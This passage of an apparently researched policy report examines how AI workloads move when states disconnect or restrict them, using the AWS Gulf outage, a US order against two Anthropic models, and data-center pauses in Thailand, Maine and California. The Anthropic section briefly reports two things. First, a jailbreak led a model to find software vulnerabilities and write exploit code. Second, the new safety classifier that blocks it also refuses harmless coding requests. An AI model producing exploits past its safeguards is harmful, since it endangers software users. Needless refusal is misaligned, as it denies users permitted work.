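Some customers recovered quickly. Careem, a Dubai ride-hailing and delivery company, moved to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike* (2026), and was fully working by 3 March. The delivery company Talabat, the trading app Sarwa and the payment firms Alaan and Hubpay also resumed service within days. EnterpriseAM moved its news site to another AWS region, then restored the missing articles by hand from copies on its office systems.

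Others took longer because the tools they needed had failed too. Amazon's main storage service began to accept new data again but could not reliably return what customers had stored before the strikes, and a key database service was down. In *When “Multi-Region Strategy” Means “Outrunning a Military Conflict”* (2026), a software consultant describes spending about a week moving one platform, with millions of users in seven countries, from Bahrain to Europe by hand because every automated migration tool was broken. Snowflake could recommend failover only to customers who already had replication.

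Banks also faced a legal obstacle to moving their workloads abroad, because the UAE normally requires them to keep customer data in the country. Around 10 March the central bank issued short-term permissions to use foreign data centers, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). Unlock Blockchain describes case-by-case approvals with no permanent change to the rules. It is unclear how much of the banks' trouble came from Amazon. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank restored its digital services after 48 hours but did not say what had caused the failure, according to The National's *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48 hour disruption* (2026).

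In late March Amazon said a large number of its Bahrain customers were already running from other parts of the world. By September it said most customers in both regions had relocated. Amazon has an interest in saying so, and it has not published a count. Ohlsen's figures support the claim that traffic left the UAE region but do not show where it went. Startmag's *The Emirates shift data traffic abroad after the attack on AWS* (2026) cites a Reuters report that affected companies preferred India and Singapore. None of this gives a leakage rate, because the share of work that moved could be much smaller than the share of customers that did, or larger.

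Amazon bore part of the cost. It waived March's usage charges in both regions, according to Network World's *Amazon waives entire month’s AWS charges after Iranian drone attack* (2026), and suspended billing after that. Tech Newsday put the waived charges at about $150 million. Haranas reports AWS revenue of $42.2 billion for the second quarter of 2026, or about $14 billion a month, which suggests that the two regions accounted for roughly 1% of AWS's revenue. Their small size must have made it far easier for Amazon to find room for their workloads elsewhere.

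Pure Data Centre Group paused its investment plans in the region. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported in September that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its expected fifth of a 5-gigawatt complex in the UAE, more than a year after the announcement. The war may explain the delay, though large leases also stall in peacetime.

### What a deliberate disconnection would change

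The customers who permanently lost data in the Gulf did so because the hardware burned, flooded or became unreachable in a war. A government that cuts the power leaves the disks intact, so it could let the operator in to copy everything out. Hospitals and firms whose records are inside would put heavy pressure on it to do so. If it refused, permanent data loss would be a policy choice, which it never was in the UAE or Bahrain.

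Advance notice matters even more. The drones struck without warning, but a government usually has to pass a law, issue an order or at least brief the grid company before it acts. The customers who moved their workloads within days using broken tools would presumably have needed less time with working tools and a week's warning. Notice is good if the government is worried about the service its residents rely on, but it could defeat the purpose if the government is trying to stop a dangerous model from being moved abroad.

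The UAE's central bank also made it easier to move workloads, because it wanted the banks open. A host state that had disconnected a facility on purpose could instead slow the exit by enforcing its data rules. But those rules mostly bind local institutions, and they would not stop a foreign company from serving its foreign customers from somewhere else.

Snowflake's AI services were among those that failed, but the customers who described their moves ran apps, websites and payment systems. None of them described moving a large training run, so the steps for doing that have to be inferred from what AI workloads need.

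### How AI work moves

An AI service needs its model's weights to restart elsewhere, and these can be copied quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second copies it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. Often no copying is needed, because an operator with users on several continents probably already keeps the weights on several continents. Disconnecting a facility makes a model unavailable elsewhere only if every copy is in that facility at the time.

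Inference then needs chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding this model takes at least 13 of them, and serving many users at once takes many such groups. The operator loads the weights, checks that the answers are correct and redirects users' requests to the new address. This could take hours if the chips are free and the software is ready. The Gulf customers' experience suggests that an unprepared operator would need days.

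*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* rates the portability of inference as only medium, because inference has to run close to users. That rating seems too low for chatbots. Singapore is about 5,800 kilometres from Dubai, and light in a fibre covers the round trip in about 58 milliseconds. Real cables take longer routes, but even double that delay is hardly noticeable in an answer that takes several seconds to write. Distance matters more for live speech or for controlling machinery.

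A training run is harder to move. Its operator regularly saves a checkpoint, a record from which the run can resume. With a common training method, a checkpoint takes about 12 bytes per parameter to store a precise copy of the weights and two running averages that guide the next adjustment. An operator that loses the building also loses all work since the last checkpoint, or the whole run if the only checkpoints were stored there. To resume elsewhere, it also needs the training data. The table's figures are for a trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens (pieces of text) at four bytes each, and a steady transfer rate of 10 gigabits per second.

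| What the operator copies | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes |
| Training checkpoint | 12 terabytes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Training text | 80 terabytes | about 18 hours |

Large operators have faster links than this, so copying would rarely delay a training run by more than a day, but finding a comparable cluster could delay it by months. The chips need to be close together, so thousands of spare ones scattered over twenty sites are of little use. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* rates the portability of training as low. A run with 60 days left would need about 240 days on a cluster a quarter of the size, if it fitted in memory at all. Switching to another maker's chips could mean rewriting and retesting software first.

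The same paper gives batch analytics a high rating, because nobody needs the results immediately and the work can run wherever and whenever there is spare capacity. Some AI jobs are similar, such as having a model sort a million documents or write practice problems for another model. They can use small amounts of spare capacity in many data centers, and an operator could move them easily.

Legal limits narrow where all of this work can move. Data residency rules usually cover customer records, so they may keep a service's stored conversations in the country while allowing the model weights to leave. Contracts may name the countries where a supplier can process data, and export rules bar advanced chips from some destinations. An operator with several regions can work around many of these limits if a permitted region has spare capacity.

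### How much work the rest of the world could take

Spare capacity elsewhere limits how much work can move at once. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing capacity and every country uses 90% of what it has. If a host state with 30 units shuts them all down, it displaces 27 units of work. The other countries have 70 units, of which 63 are busy, so they can take 7 of the 27 displaced units, or about 26%.

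The general version replaces the numbers with letters. Let s be the host's share of world capacity and u the utilization, the fraction of capacity in use. The displaced work is s·u. The other countries hold 1 − s of the capacity, and a fraction 1 − u of that is free, so their spare capacity is (1 − s)(1 − u). Dividing the second by the first gives

share absorbed at once = min(1, (1 − s)(1 − u) / (s·u))

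The "min" caps the result at 1, since nobody can absorb more work than the host displaces. The result is 1 when s is at most 1 − u, which means the rest of the world can take all the work if the closing country's share of world capacity is no larger than the share that is idle worldwide.

| Host's share of world capacity | 80% utilization | 90% utilization | 95% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
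| 10% | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| 30% | 58% | 26% | 12% |
| 75% | 8% | 4% | 2% |

The bottom row is close to the US share of AI computing. Almost every other country belongs in the first row or between the first two. Amazon's Gulf regions also fit the first row, if their share of capacity was close to their share of revenue, about 1%. At 90% utilization, the rest of Amazon's network would have had eleven times the spare capacity needed to take on the Gulf workloads. The formula would have predicted that customers could move as soon as they had their data, which is roughly what happened.

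It also casts doubt on the leakage rate in the three-state example, where state A closed half of the world's units and 60% of them moved to other states. If A also had half of the world's computing capacity, the other states could take 60% of its work at once only if every state ran at 62.5% utilization or less. At 90% utilization, they could take 11%. A would act alone in that example if the leakage rate were below 40%, so immediate leakage is less of a deterrent to a large host than the example assumed.

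### Where the formula misleads

Its most serious weakness is that it treats all work alike. When capacity runs short, prices rise and the customers who value computing most get what is available. In the example of the 30-unit host, with 27 units of displaced work and 7 units of room, suppose 2 of the 27 belong to a dangerous operation whose owner will pay almost anything. Both units find a place, so leakage of the dangerous operation is 100% even though total leakage is 26%. The 20 units left without a place are all harmless work.

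A ban on one use of AI would do even less to make capacity scarce for that use. If the host state forbids the dangerous operation but leaves the chips running, it frees 2 units of capacity at home. Customers elsewhere can move harmless work there, which makes room abroad for the dangerous work, and world capacity does not shrink. A government that relies on scarcity to limit leakage would have to close whole facilities and accept much larger losses.

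The formula also assumes that every free chip can do any job. Some chips are the wrong type, sit in groups too small for the model or lack the right software. If only half of the spare capacity is usable, the share absorbed from a 10% host at 90% utilization falls from 100% to 50%, and the share absorbed from a 30% host falls to 13%. The usable part could be close to zero for large training runs, though it might be nearly all of the spare capacity for batch work.

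Utilization also differs between countries, and the result is very sensitive to how busy the other countries are. If the host with 30% of capacity runs at 90% utilization and the rest of the world runs at 80%, the rest can absorb 52% of the displaced work. If the rest runs at 97%, it can absorb only 8%. The 90% in the main example is an assumption, and utilization is hard to measure. A company may have reserved chips that it isn't using, which are spare only if it agrees to share them. Chips that are always busy may still be working inefficiently, so better software could fit in more jobs.

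The scarcity of computing capacity in 2026 suggests a high figure. Haranas quotes Justin Copie, the head of a company that sells AWS services, as saying that people don't realise "how scarce the compute capacity and the [AI] inference capacity is today". Copie has an interest in Amazon building more. Operators facing a shortage can make room for displaced work without adding chips by switching users to smaller models, slowing down free accounts or delaying batch work until night.

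### What new construction changes

Capacity can grow over several years. Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure, and Copie expects such spending to produce returns two to four years later. Rebuilding on the old site can be slow. Six months after the strikes, Amazon was still replacing equipment in the UAE and had no completion date, though repairs in a war zone are a poor guide to repairs elsewhere.

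Growth in other countries' capacity does not necessarily raise the share of displaced work they absorb. If they build only what they had planned and their own demand grows just as fast, their facilities stay 90% busy and the formula gives the same share every year. Leakage rises when they build more than they had planned, most likely using chips that the closed country would have bought and that chipmakers still want to sell.

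Suppose that world capacity and demand both grow 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of AI chip sales, and that every new chip meant for the closed country goes elsewhere. After a year, world capacity would have grown from 100 units to 250, or 220 without the 30 original units in the closed country. The other countries' own work would use 157.5 of these, leaving 62.5 for the 67.5 units of work that the closed country would have been doing by then. The other countries could therefore absorb 93% of its work, up from 26% at the start.

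| Host's share when it closes | At once | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 26% | 93% | 100% |
| 75% | 4% | 70% | 97% |

The later columns are upper limits, because diverted chips need buildings and power as well as buyers. The bottom row is especially optimistic, since countries that started with 25 units between them would have to install 150 more in one year. To do that, they would need permits and grid connections much faster than usual. If the closed country were the United States, its export rules could also keep many of the chips from reaching them.

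When a large host state closes its facilities, most of the work therefore probably can't resume elsewhere for a year or more. The delay helps most if the government uses it to persuade other states to join. A host with a few percent of world capacity can expect the work to resume in days, as it did for Careem, unless the operator has nowhere else to run it.

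## The June 2026 United States order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to work more closely with it on security, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

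The order was an export control on access to models. Nobody disconnected an AI facility or moved any machines, so this case is about customers. In the Gulf, Amazon's customers could move their workloads to other countries and stay with Amazon. Fable 5's customers could only switch to other models, because the order covered foreign users wherever they were and Anthropic had withdrawn the model everywhere.

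### From release to withdrawal in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix security holes in software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get US permission before any foreign national could use either model, The Edge Singapore reported. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users'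 nationality in real time, so it blocked all users, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon, one of the company's largest investors, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The dispute may have begun before that report. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico story that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

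Anthropic tested weaker models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, anyone who wanted those vulnerabilities only had to switch models, and the leakage rate for that use could have been close to 100% from the first evening. The government may have feared a wider danger than the one report showed. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model, and a jailbreak that removed all of Fable 5's safeguards would presumably expose the same ability, which no rival model could have replaced.

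On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Four days later it dropped the controls on both models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reports the terms set out by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic would search its models for security risks and fix them, tell the government about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models. In its own, more specific list, Anthropic promised government testers staff, computing power and earlier access to new models. It had also trained a smaller AI system to screen requests. This new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases.

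### How far this resembles a disconnection

The United States is Anthropic's home state, so it could give the company an order that applied to customers in every country. Most host states lack that power over the foreign companies in their data centers, and those companies could keep serving the same customers from another country. The June order therefore provides no evidence of how quickly an operator can move a workload, or of what residents lose when a local facility shuts down. The chips also kept running, presumably on other Claude models, so the order did not make computing scarcer.

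The order can show how customers behave when a supplier's best product disappears overnight and close substitutes remain. Customers would face the same situation after a disconnection if the operator had no spare capacity elsewhere.

Even for that purpose the case is seriously limited, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few firms could have built anything important on it. A hospital that had used a model for two years would find it much harder to switch, and would suffer more in the meantime.

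### Traffic on OpenRouter

The most detailed figures on where customers went come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. *Quantitative Analysis*, an article based on OpenRouter's daily data, calculates each company's share of prompt tokens, the pieces of text users send to a model. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of the order to 17.6% two weeks later, while the share of GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from zero to 6.7%. The article concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

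However, total traffic was growing, so the shares overstate Anthropic's loss. The table converts the shares into trillions of tokens.

| Week | All models | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's volume | GLM's share | GLM's volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 0% | 0 |
| 9–15 June | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 | 0% | 0 |
| 16–22 June | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 4.7% | 1.5 |
| 23–29 June | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 6.7% | 2.1 |

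Anthropic's volume fell by about 0.3 trillion tokens, or 5%, while GLM's rose by 2.1 trillion. Even if every token Anthropic lost had gone to GLM, those tokens would account for only about 15% of GLM's rise.

That comparison slightly understates Anthropic's loss, because its traffic might have grown with the market without the order. With 20.7% of the final week's traffic, it would have handled 6.6 trillion tokens, 1 trillion more than it did. But that share includes the excitement around Fable 5's launch. Using Anthropic's share from the week before the launch, the shortfall is only about 0.5 trillion. Even without its best model, Anthropic handled more traffic at the end of June than it had before that model's release.

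Other companies' shares moved as much without a comparable reason. The share of MiniMax, a Chinese developer that no government had acted against, fell from 15.6% to 11.3% in the same two weeks, a bigger drop than Anthropic's.

Many of the people who lost access to Fable 5 probably stayed with Anthropic, since they could switch to Opus 4.8, the company's next-best model, by changing a setting. Digital Today lists three older Claude models among the ten most used on OpenRouter in the week to 15 June. Calculating a leakage rate would require data on Fable 5's traffic before the order and on where its users went, and neither can be determined from company totals.

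The totals are uncertain. Digital Today gives OpenRouter's own figure for the week to 15 June as 47.1 trillion tokens, against 29 trillion in *Quantitative Analysis*. The lower figure leaves out the text that models write, which may explain part of the gap. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) puts GLM-5.2, the newest GLM model, at about 570 billion tokens a day on a platform that handles 250 trillion a month. That is just under 7%, close to the share in the table. But the same calculation gives the Chinese company DeepSeek 36%, compared with 22% in *Quantitative Analysis*. Differences of this size are too small to explain GLM's growth, but they may be large enough to explain a three-point fall in Anthropic's share.

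### Why GLM grew

GLM-5.2 came out within days of the order. It ranked second only to Opus 4.8 across three tests of long coding tasks, according to *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*, and it cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5. It would have attracted developers even without the order.

Daily traffic helps separate the effect of GLM-5.2's release from the effect of the order. Traffic to GLM-5.1, the model Z.ai already had on OpenRouter, fell from about 63 billion tokens a day to 42 billion on the Saturday after the order, 36 billion on the Sunday and 50 billion on the Monday. It should have risen at once if the order had sent people looking for a Chinese alternative. GLM traffic jumped to 262 billion on the Tuesday, the first day GLM-5.2 appears in the data.

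In these daily figures, GLM's share rose from about 1%, not from zero, to about 7% with the older model included. The weekly shares seem to count only GLM-5.2.

The timing suggests that the new model mattered more than the order. The order could still have added to the model's effect, since developers who had just lost Fable 5 may have been keener to try GLM-5.2. Z.ai's marketing appealed to such developers. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, quotes the company's statement that frontier AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Z.ai's shares rose more than 30% on the Monday.

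Chinese models also led on OpenRouter well before June. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that by April Chinese companies accounted for more than half of the tokens it tracked. Sacra puts their share at around 2% in mid-2025 and links the increase to developers using cheap models for easier tasks. GLM's rise in June fits that trend regardless of the government's action against Fable 5.

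OpenRouter's users are among the customers most able to switch suppliers, because one account gives them access to hundreds of models without a new contract. A bank would have to review the new supplier's security, retest its own software and perhaps wait for a contract to expire. If a sudden ban moved only a few percent of traffic on OpenRouter, it probably moved a smaller share of large firms' traffic in the same three weeks.

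Token counts are also a poor guide to lost revenue. Gordon lists a million output tokens at $50 for Fable 5 and $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. One Fable 5 output token therefore brings in about as much as 14 from V4 Pro, so an expensive supplier with a small share of traffic can still earn a large share of revenue.

### What businesses paid for

Spending records show no lasting loss for Anthropic among American businesses. Ramp, which issues company payment cards, tracks which AI suppliers its customers pay. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that 43.5% of businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from the month before, so the June share was about 42.4%. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* gives 43.8% for August.

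Those percentages would still count a business that halved its spending on Claude, and they leave out foreign customers, whom the order targeted. They are good evidence that American businesses did not abandon Anthropic altogether, but weak evidence about anything else.

*How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, from Slash, another card company, reports that Anthropic retook the lead from OpenAI in July. The two companies together held 97.5% of the AI spending Slash identified in June and 97.8% in July, so if some of Slash's customers did move their spending away from Anthropic in June, most of it must have gone to OpenAI. However, card data can miss open-weight models that firms run on their own machines.

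Anthropic's revenue kept growing, though more slowly after July. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* puts its annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in July, up from roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, which he considers disappointing for Anthropic. He blames strong competition, unpopular Claude models and Fable 5's rules on keeping customer data, and does not mention the June order. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, so the order's effect on quarterly revenue would be hard to separate from the effect of that release.

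Businesses had limited demand for Fable 5 even when they could buy it. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, thinks most businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. If a government withdrew a model that customers depended on, the reaction would probably be much stronger.

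Businesses are moving more slowly towards open-weight models. The share paying for platforms that serve these models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Thomson Reuters announced in August that an in-house model, built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, would take over some document review from Claude. The company's chief technology officer said businesses could get useful results at lower cost this way. The June order may have strengthened the case for such moves, but the lower cost was enough to justify them.

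### Reactions abroad

The order gave foreign governments and firms a new reason to see American models as a risk. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Gordon that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality. He expected customers to explore models from Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and Chinese developers.

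Japan and South Korea were among about 15 countries whose institutions had gained access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, and reactions there differed. Sung Kim, founder of the Korean AI company Upstage, called for the country to become as self-reliant as it could. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences. That would protect it from a dispute between Washington and Anthropic, but OpenAI is subject to the same export law. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

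Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might gradually move to domestic models, but noted that Europe had no real competitor to the American ones. South Korea was already funding a competition to develop Korean-language models before June, so its later spending on national AI was not only a response to the order. These reactions are mostly statements of intent from the first few days and cannot show how many foreign customers eventually left.

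The order may also change how companies comply with future orders. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. With such controls in June, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, and only foreigners would have lost service. A government would probably find it easier to repeat an order that cut off only foreigners.

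### Why the risk to customers did not stop the order

Companies normally lose foreign customers under an export control, and that is partly its purpose. The US government wanted to keep foreign nationals from using two models it considered dangerous. If a few foreign users switched to a weaker model from Z.ai, the order had still worked as intended. Like China when it banned Bitcoin mining, the United States could achieve much of what it wanted without other countries joining in.

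The government also had little reason to expect an equal substitute abroad. DeepSeek estimated that its own models were three to six months behind the best. That gap matters less if weaker models can already do the dangerous thing, as Anthropic argued about the Amazon report.

The government risked little by issuing the order, because Anthropic and its customers bore the immediate losses and another letter could restore access. Officials have not explained how much weight they gave to lost sales. They may have considered the risk and accepted it, or hardly thought about it in the three days after the launch.

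There is little evidence that fear of foreign competition hastened the reversal. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. But the first easing of the controls, on 26 June, applied only to American organisations and did nothing to win back foreign customers. The request to OpenAI is also evidence against this explanation, because a government alarmed by GLM's growth would be unlikely to hold back a second American model.

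Pressure on Anthropic is easier to document. The company was preparing to go public at a value of nearly $1 trillion, and Semafor reported that many of its staff went to Washington in the week after the order. Once the government had lifted the order, the forecasting firm FutureSearch's pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value recovered from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. Investors' main concern may therefore have been a small chance of a long shutdown. Anthropic made concessions on testing and safeguards that it had not offered on 12 June, so fear of losing business probably sped up the settlement, mainly by making the company more willing to compromise.

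### Who paid

Customers everywhere lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks, though they could still use Opus 4.8. Some of the organisations using Mythos 5 for cyber defence waited longer to get it back, including friendly foreign ones, although the order was meant to keep a hacking tool from hostile foreigners. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for the rest of its partners, at home and abroad.

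Users were still worse off after the models came back, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and Fable 5 passes those to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic lost sales, which it has not quantified, and took on the expense of the government's testing programme. It warned investors in its share prospectus that similar restrictions could return and damage its reputation whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

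The US government's own costs are harder to see and may come later. Fortune suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. If developers delay products or foreign buyers commit to other suppliers, the United States will lose some tax revenue and influence. A small host state that disconnected a foreign company's facility would find it harder to shift the costs to others, because it would itself lose the taxes and investment.

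## Governments that acted or held back over new AI investment

Judging how often the fear of losing business stops a government requires cases where a government considered a restriction and then dropped or softened it. China and the United States both went ahead, so they cannot help answer this question. Cases of governments holding back are harder to find because officials who give up early never draft a rule. Three decisions are documented well enough to examine: the veto of Maine's bill to pause large data centers, the veto of California's AI safety bill, and the European Union's delay of parts of its AI Act. Thailand is a useful comparison because it paused new data centers while competing hard for them.

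Only future investment was at stake in these decisions. None of them would have disconnected a working AI facility.

### Thailand's pause

On 4 September 2026 a new Thai government board announced a halt to 49 data centers under construction and 117 awaiting permission. Only 35 were then operating in the country. The government controlled permits for the 117, but Danucha Pichayanan, who heads the state planning agency, told the news agency AFP that "we don't have the power to suspend" work on the other 49 and that developers had only been asked to cooperate, according to Gulf Times' *Thailand moves to tighten data centre rules* (2026). The Nation's *Thailand pauses 166 data centre projects to rewrite rules* (2026) overstates the government's action by describing an order covering all 166 projects. It is unclear how many of the 49 sites stopped work.

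Stan (2026), in *Thailand halts 49 data centres, more than it has running*, traces the pause to local complaints about a data center next to a Bangkok hospital, which revealed that developers could get permits for data centers by classing them as warehouses. The energy ministry also said that a Bangkok data center was storing 200,000 litres of diesel underground without permission. Officials worried too about water, electricity and how little Thailand gained from buildings that employ few people. None of the reasons they gave concerned what the AI models might do. Thailand would have solved its problems with noise, diesel and water even if the paused projects had all gone to Malaysia, so it only had to weigh those problems against the lost investment.

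That investment was large, though the published figures conflict. Thailand's Board of Investment, which grants tax breaks, approved 88 AI and data-center projects worth 886 billion baht ($27 billion) in the first half of 2026, according to w.media's *Thailand freezes construction of 49 data centers* (2026). But Developing Telecoms' *Thailand puts brakes on 49 data centre projects as it reviews regulations* gives 913 billion baht for three approvals in May alone. The Nation's *Thailand tackles data centre loopholes amid divided views* (2026) says the board had stopped approving new data centers in April, which doesn't fit either figure.

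The size of the 49 paused projects can only be guessed. The Straits Times' *Thailand sets new rules for data centres as applications surge* (2026) reports that in February Thailand had 42 data centers with a combined computing load of 3,400 megawatts and about 750 billion baht of investment. If the 49 projects were the same average size, they would total roughly 4,000 megawatts and 875 billion baht. The true total could be very different, because the six applications in Bangkok were for only 9 to 23 megawatts each.

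Thai officials and commentators were well aware of rival hosts. Ekniti Nitithanprapas, the finance minister who chairs the board, said the decision did not mean Thailand was "closing the door to data-center investment" and called the industry critical to the country's competitiveness. Narongchai Akrasanee, a former commerce minister, had warned the day before the board met that investment could move elsewhere. In October, Durongkaveroj and Jatusripitak (2026), in *Thailand’s Data Centre Rush*, named Malaysia and the Indonesian island of Batam as the most likely destinations, but they mainly criticized Thailand for attracting investors first and thinking about conditions later. They also found that TikTok alone accounted for more than half of the data-center investment that companies had applied to make between 2024 and March 2026. That concentration makes Thailand more vulnerable to one company's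 decision to leave.

Malaysia was becoming less generous at the same time, so a developer that left Thailand in September could not count on better terms there. In late July a senior Malaysian treasury official said that incentives for data centers had perhaps been too successful, and the government began to review its electricity prices, while taking care not to price itself out of the regional market. Before the pause, the research firm BMI had expected investment to move from crowded Johor, in southern Malaysia, to Thailand, TechNode Global reported.

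Some developers seem to have adapted instead of leaving. *Developers are rethinking data center design* (Tsui, 2026) reports that developers were changing their designs in response to the backlash in Asia. Semafor's *Asian data center boom faces backlash* (2026) cites a finding by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that companies were shifting to areas with less opposition while total demand held up. Such an area can be an industrial estate in the same country.

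### What Thailand decided

The board promised new rules within a month, but the cabinet did not approve them until 10 November. The rules limit noise at the edge of a site to 70 decibels, require operators to recirculate cooling water, and steer data centers that use more than 20 megawatts into industrial zones, according to The Korea Herald's *Thailand sets noise, water use limits for data centers* (2026). Eligible projects approved before 14 August have a year to meet the environmental guidelines. Xinhua's *Thailand sets data center rules to balance investment, resource use* (2026) reports that existing data centers can keep running while they adapt, but projects still awaiting permits must meet the standards before they open. The government is also setting up a single office to speed up approvals, and Danucha expects new applications to open in early 2027.

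The review also found that more than 110 applicants had asked for over 30,000 megawatts of electricity, not far below Thailand's record peak demand. Ekniti said that at most a quarter of them had genuine plans to invest. Of the 57 projects with formal approval, 17 were operating, 20 had construction permits and 20 were still preparing. A committee will now recheck all 57 and drop any whose owners are not really investing, according to the Thai news site ThaiPublica (2026).

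Estimates of what a pause costs should discount applications heavily. If three-quarters of the applicants were never going to build, a count of lapsed applications could overstate the loss fourfold. Developers can also apply in two countries and build in one, so a lapsed application in Thailand followed by a project in Malaysia doesn't necessarily mean that the project moved.

The November reports name no developer that moved a paused project abroad, but a company that chose Johor in October might not announce it for months. Fear of losing projects to rival hosts did not stop Thailand from acting, though it may explain why the government kept the pause short, asked builders to stop instead of trying to force them, and gave early projects time to comply.

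### Maine's bill and one paper mill

Maine's bill, LD 307, would have stopped construction of large data centers until November 2027 and created a council to evaluate new proposals. The state House passed it on 6 April 2026. *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, predicted that the Senate and the governor would approve it too. The legislature sent the bill to Governor Janet Mills, but she vetoed it later that month and the House failed to override the veto.

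Mills called a pause "appropriate" given what very large data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states. She objected to the bill because lawmakers had refused to exempt a project of about $550 million at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. She said the project had "strong local support" and indicated that she would have signed the bill with that exemption.

This is the clearest of the three cases in which the loss of investment stopped a government, but the investment was a single project with a known site. Mills was willing to risk losing unknown data centers that might have come to Maine before late 2027, and she showed little sign of fearing a general flight of business to New Hampshire. Governments probably give announced investment far more weight than the same sum in hypothetical future projects, because a named project has workers, a mayor and a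 local newspaper behind it. Thailand also gave better terms to projects already under way.

Larger states acted a few months later. In July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the very large kind that cloud companies run. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas announced a moratorium until regulators had audited the state's data centers, The New Republic reports. Texas had been adding data centers very quickly, so it had a lot of investment to lose. Abbott may have judged that developers would wait for a state with so much land and power, which a smaller state has less reason to expect.

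Some opponents of state pauses want Congress or the courts to block them. In the Washington Examiner's *States shouldn't reap AI benefits without bearing costs* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute argues that bans push data centers into less efficient places and raise costs for the whole country. If he is right about where the projects go, much of what a state ban displaces stays in the United States. But he complains that states are too willing to act and let others bear the burden, which is the opposite of being deterred by first-mover costs.

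### California's veto of SB 1047

Of these measures, California's SB 1047 came closest to addressing disconnection. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to verify the identities of their biggest customers and be able to shut down those customers' computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

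Opponents had argued that companies would leave. OpenAI wrote in August 2024 that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to "leave the state in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that this made no sense, because it would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever its offices were. To avoid the bill, a developer would have had to give up the Californian market; moving a data center to Nevada would not have exempted it.

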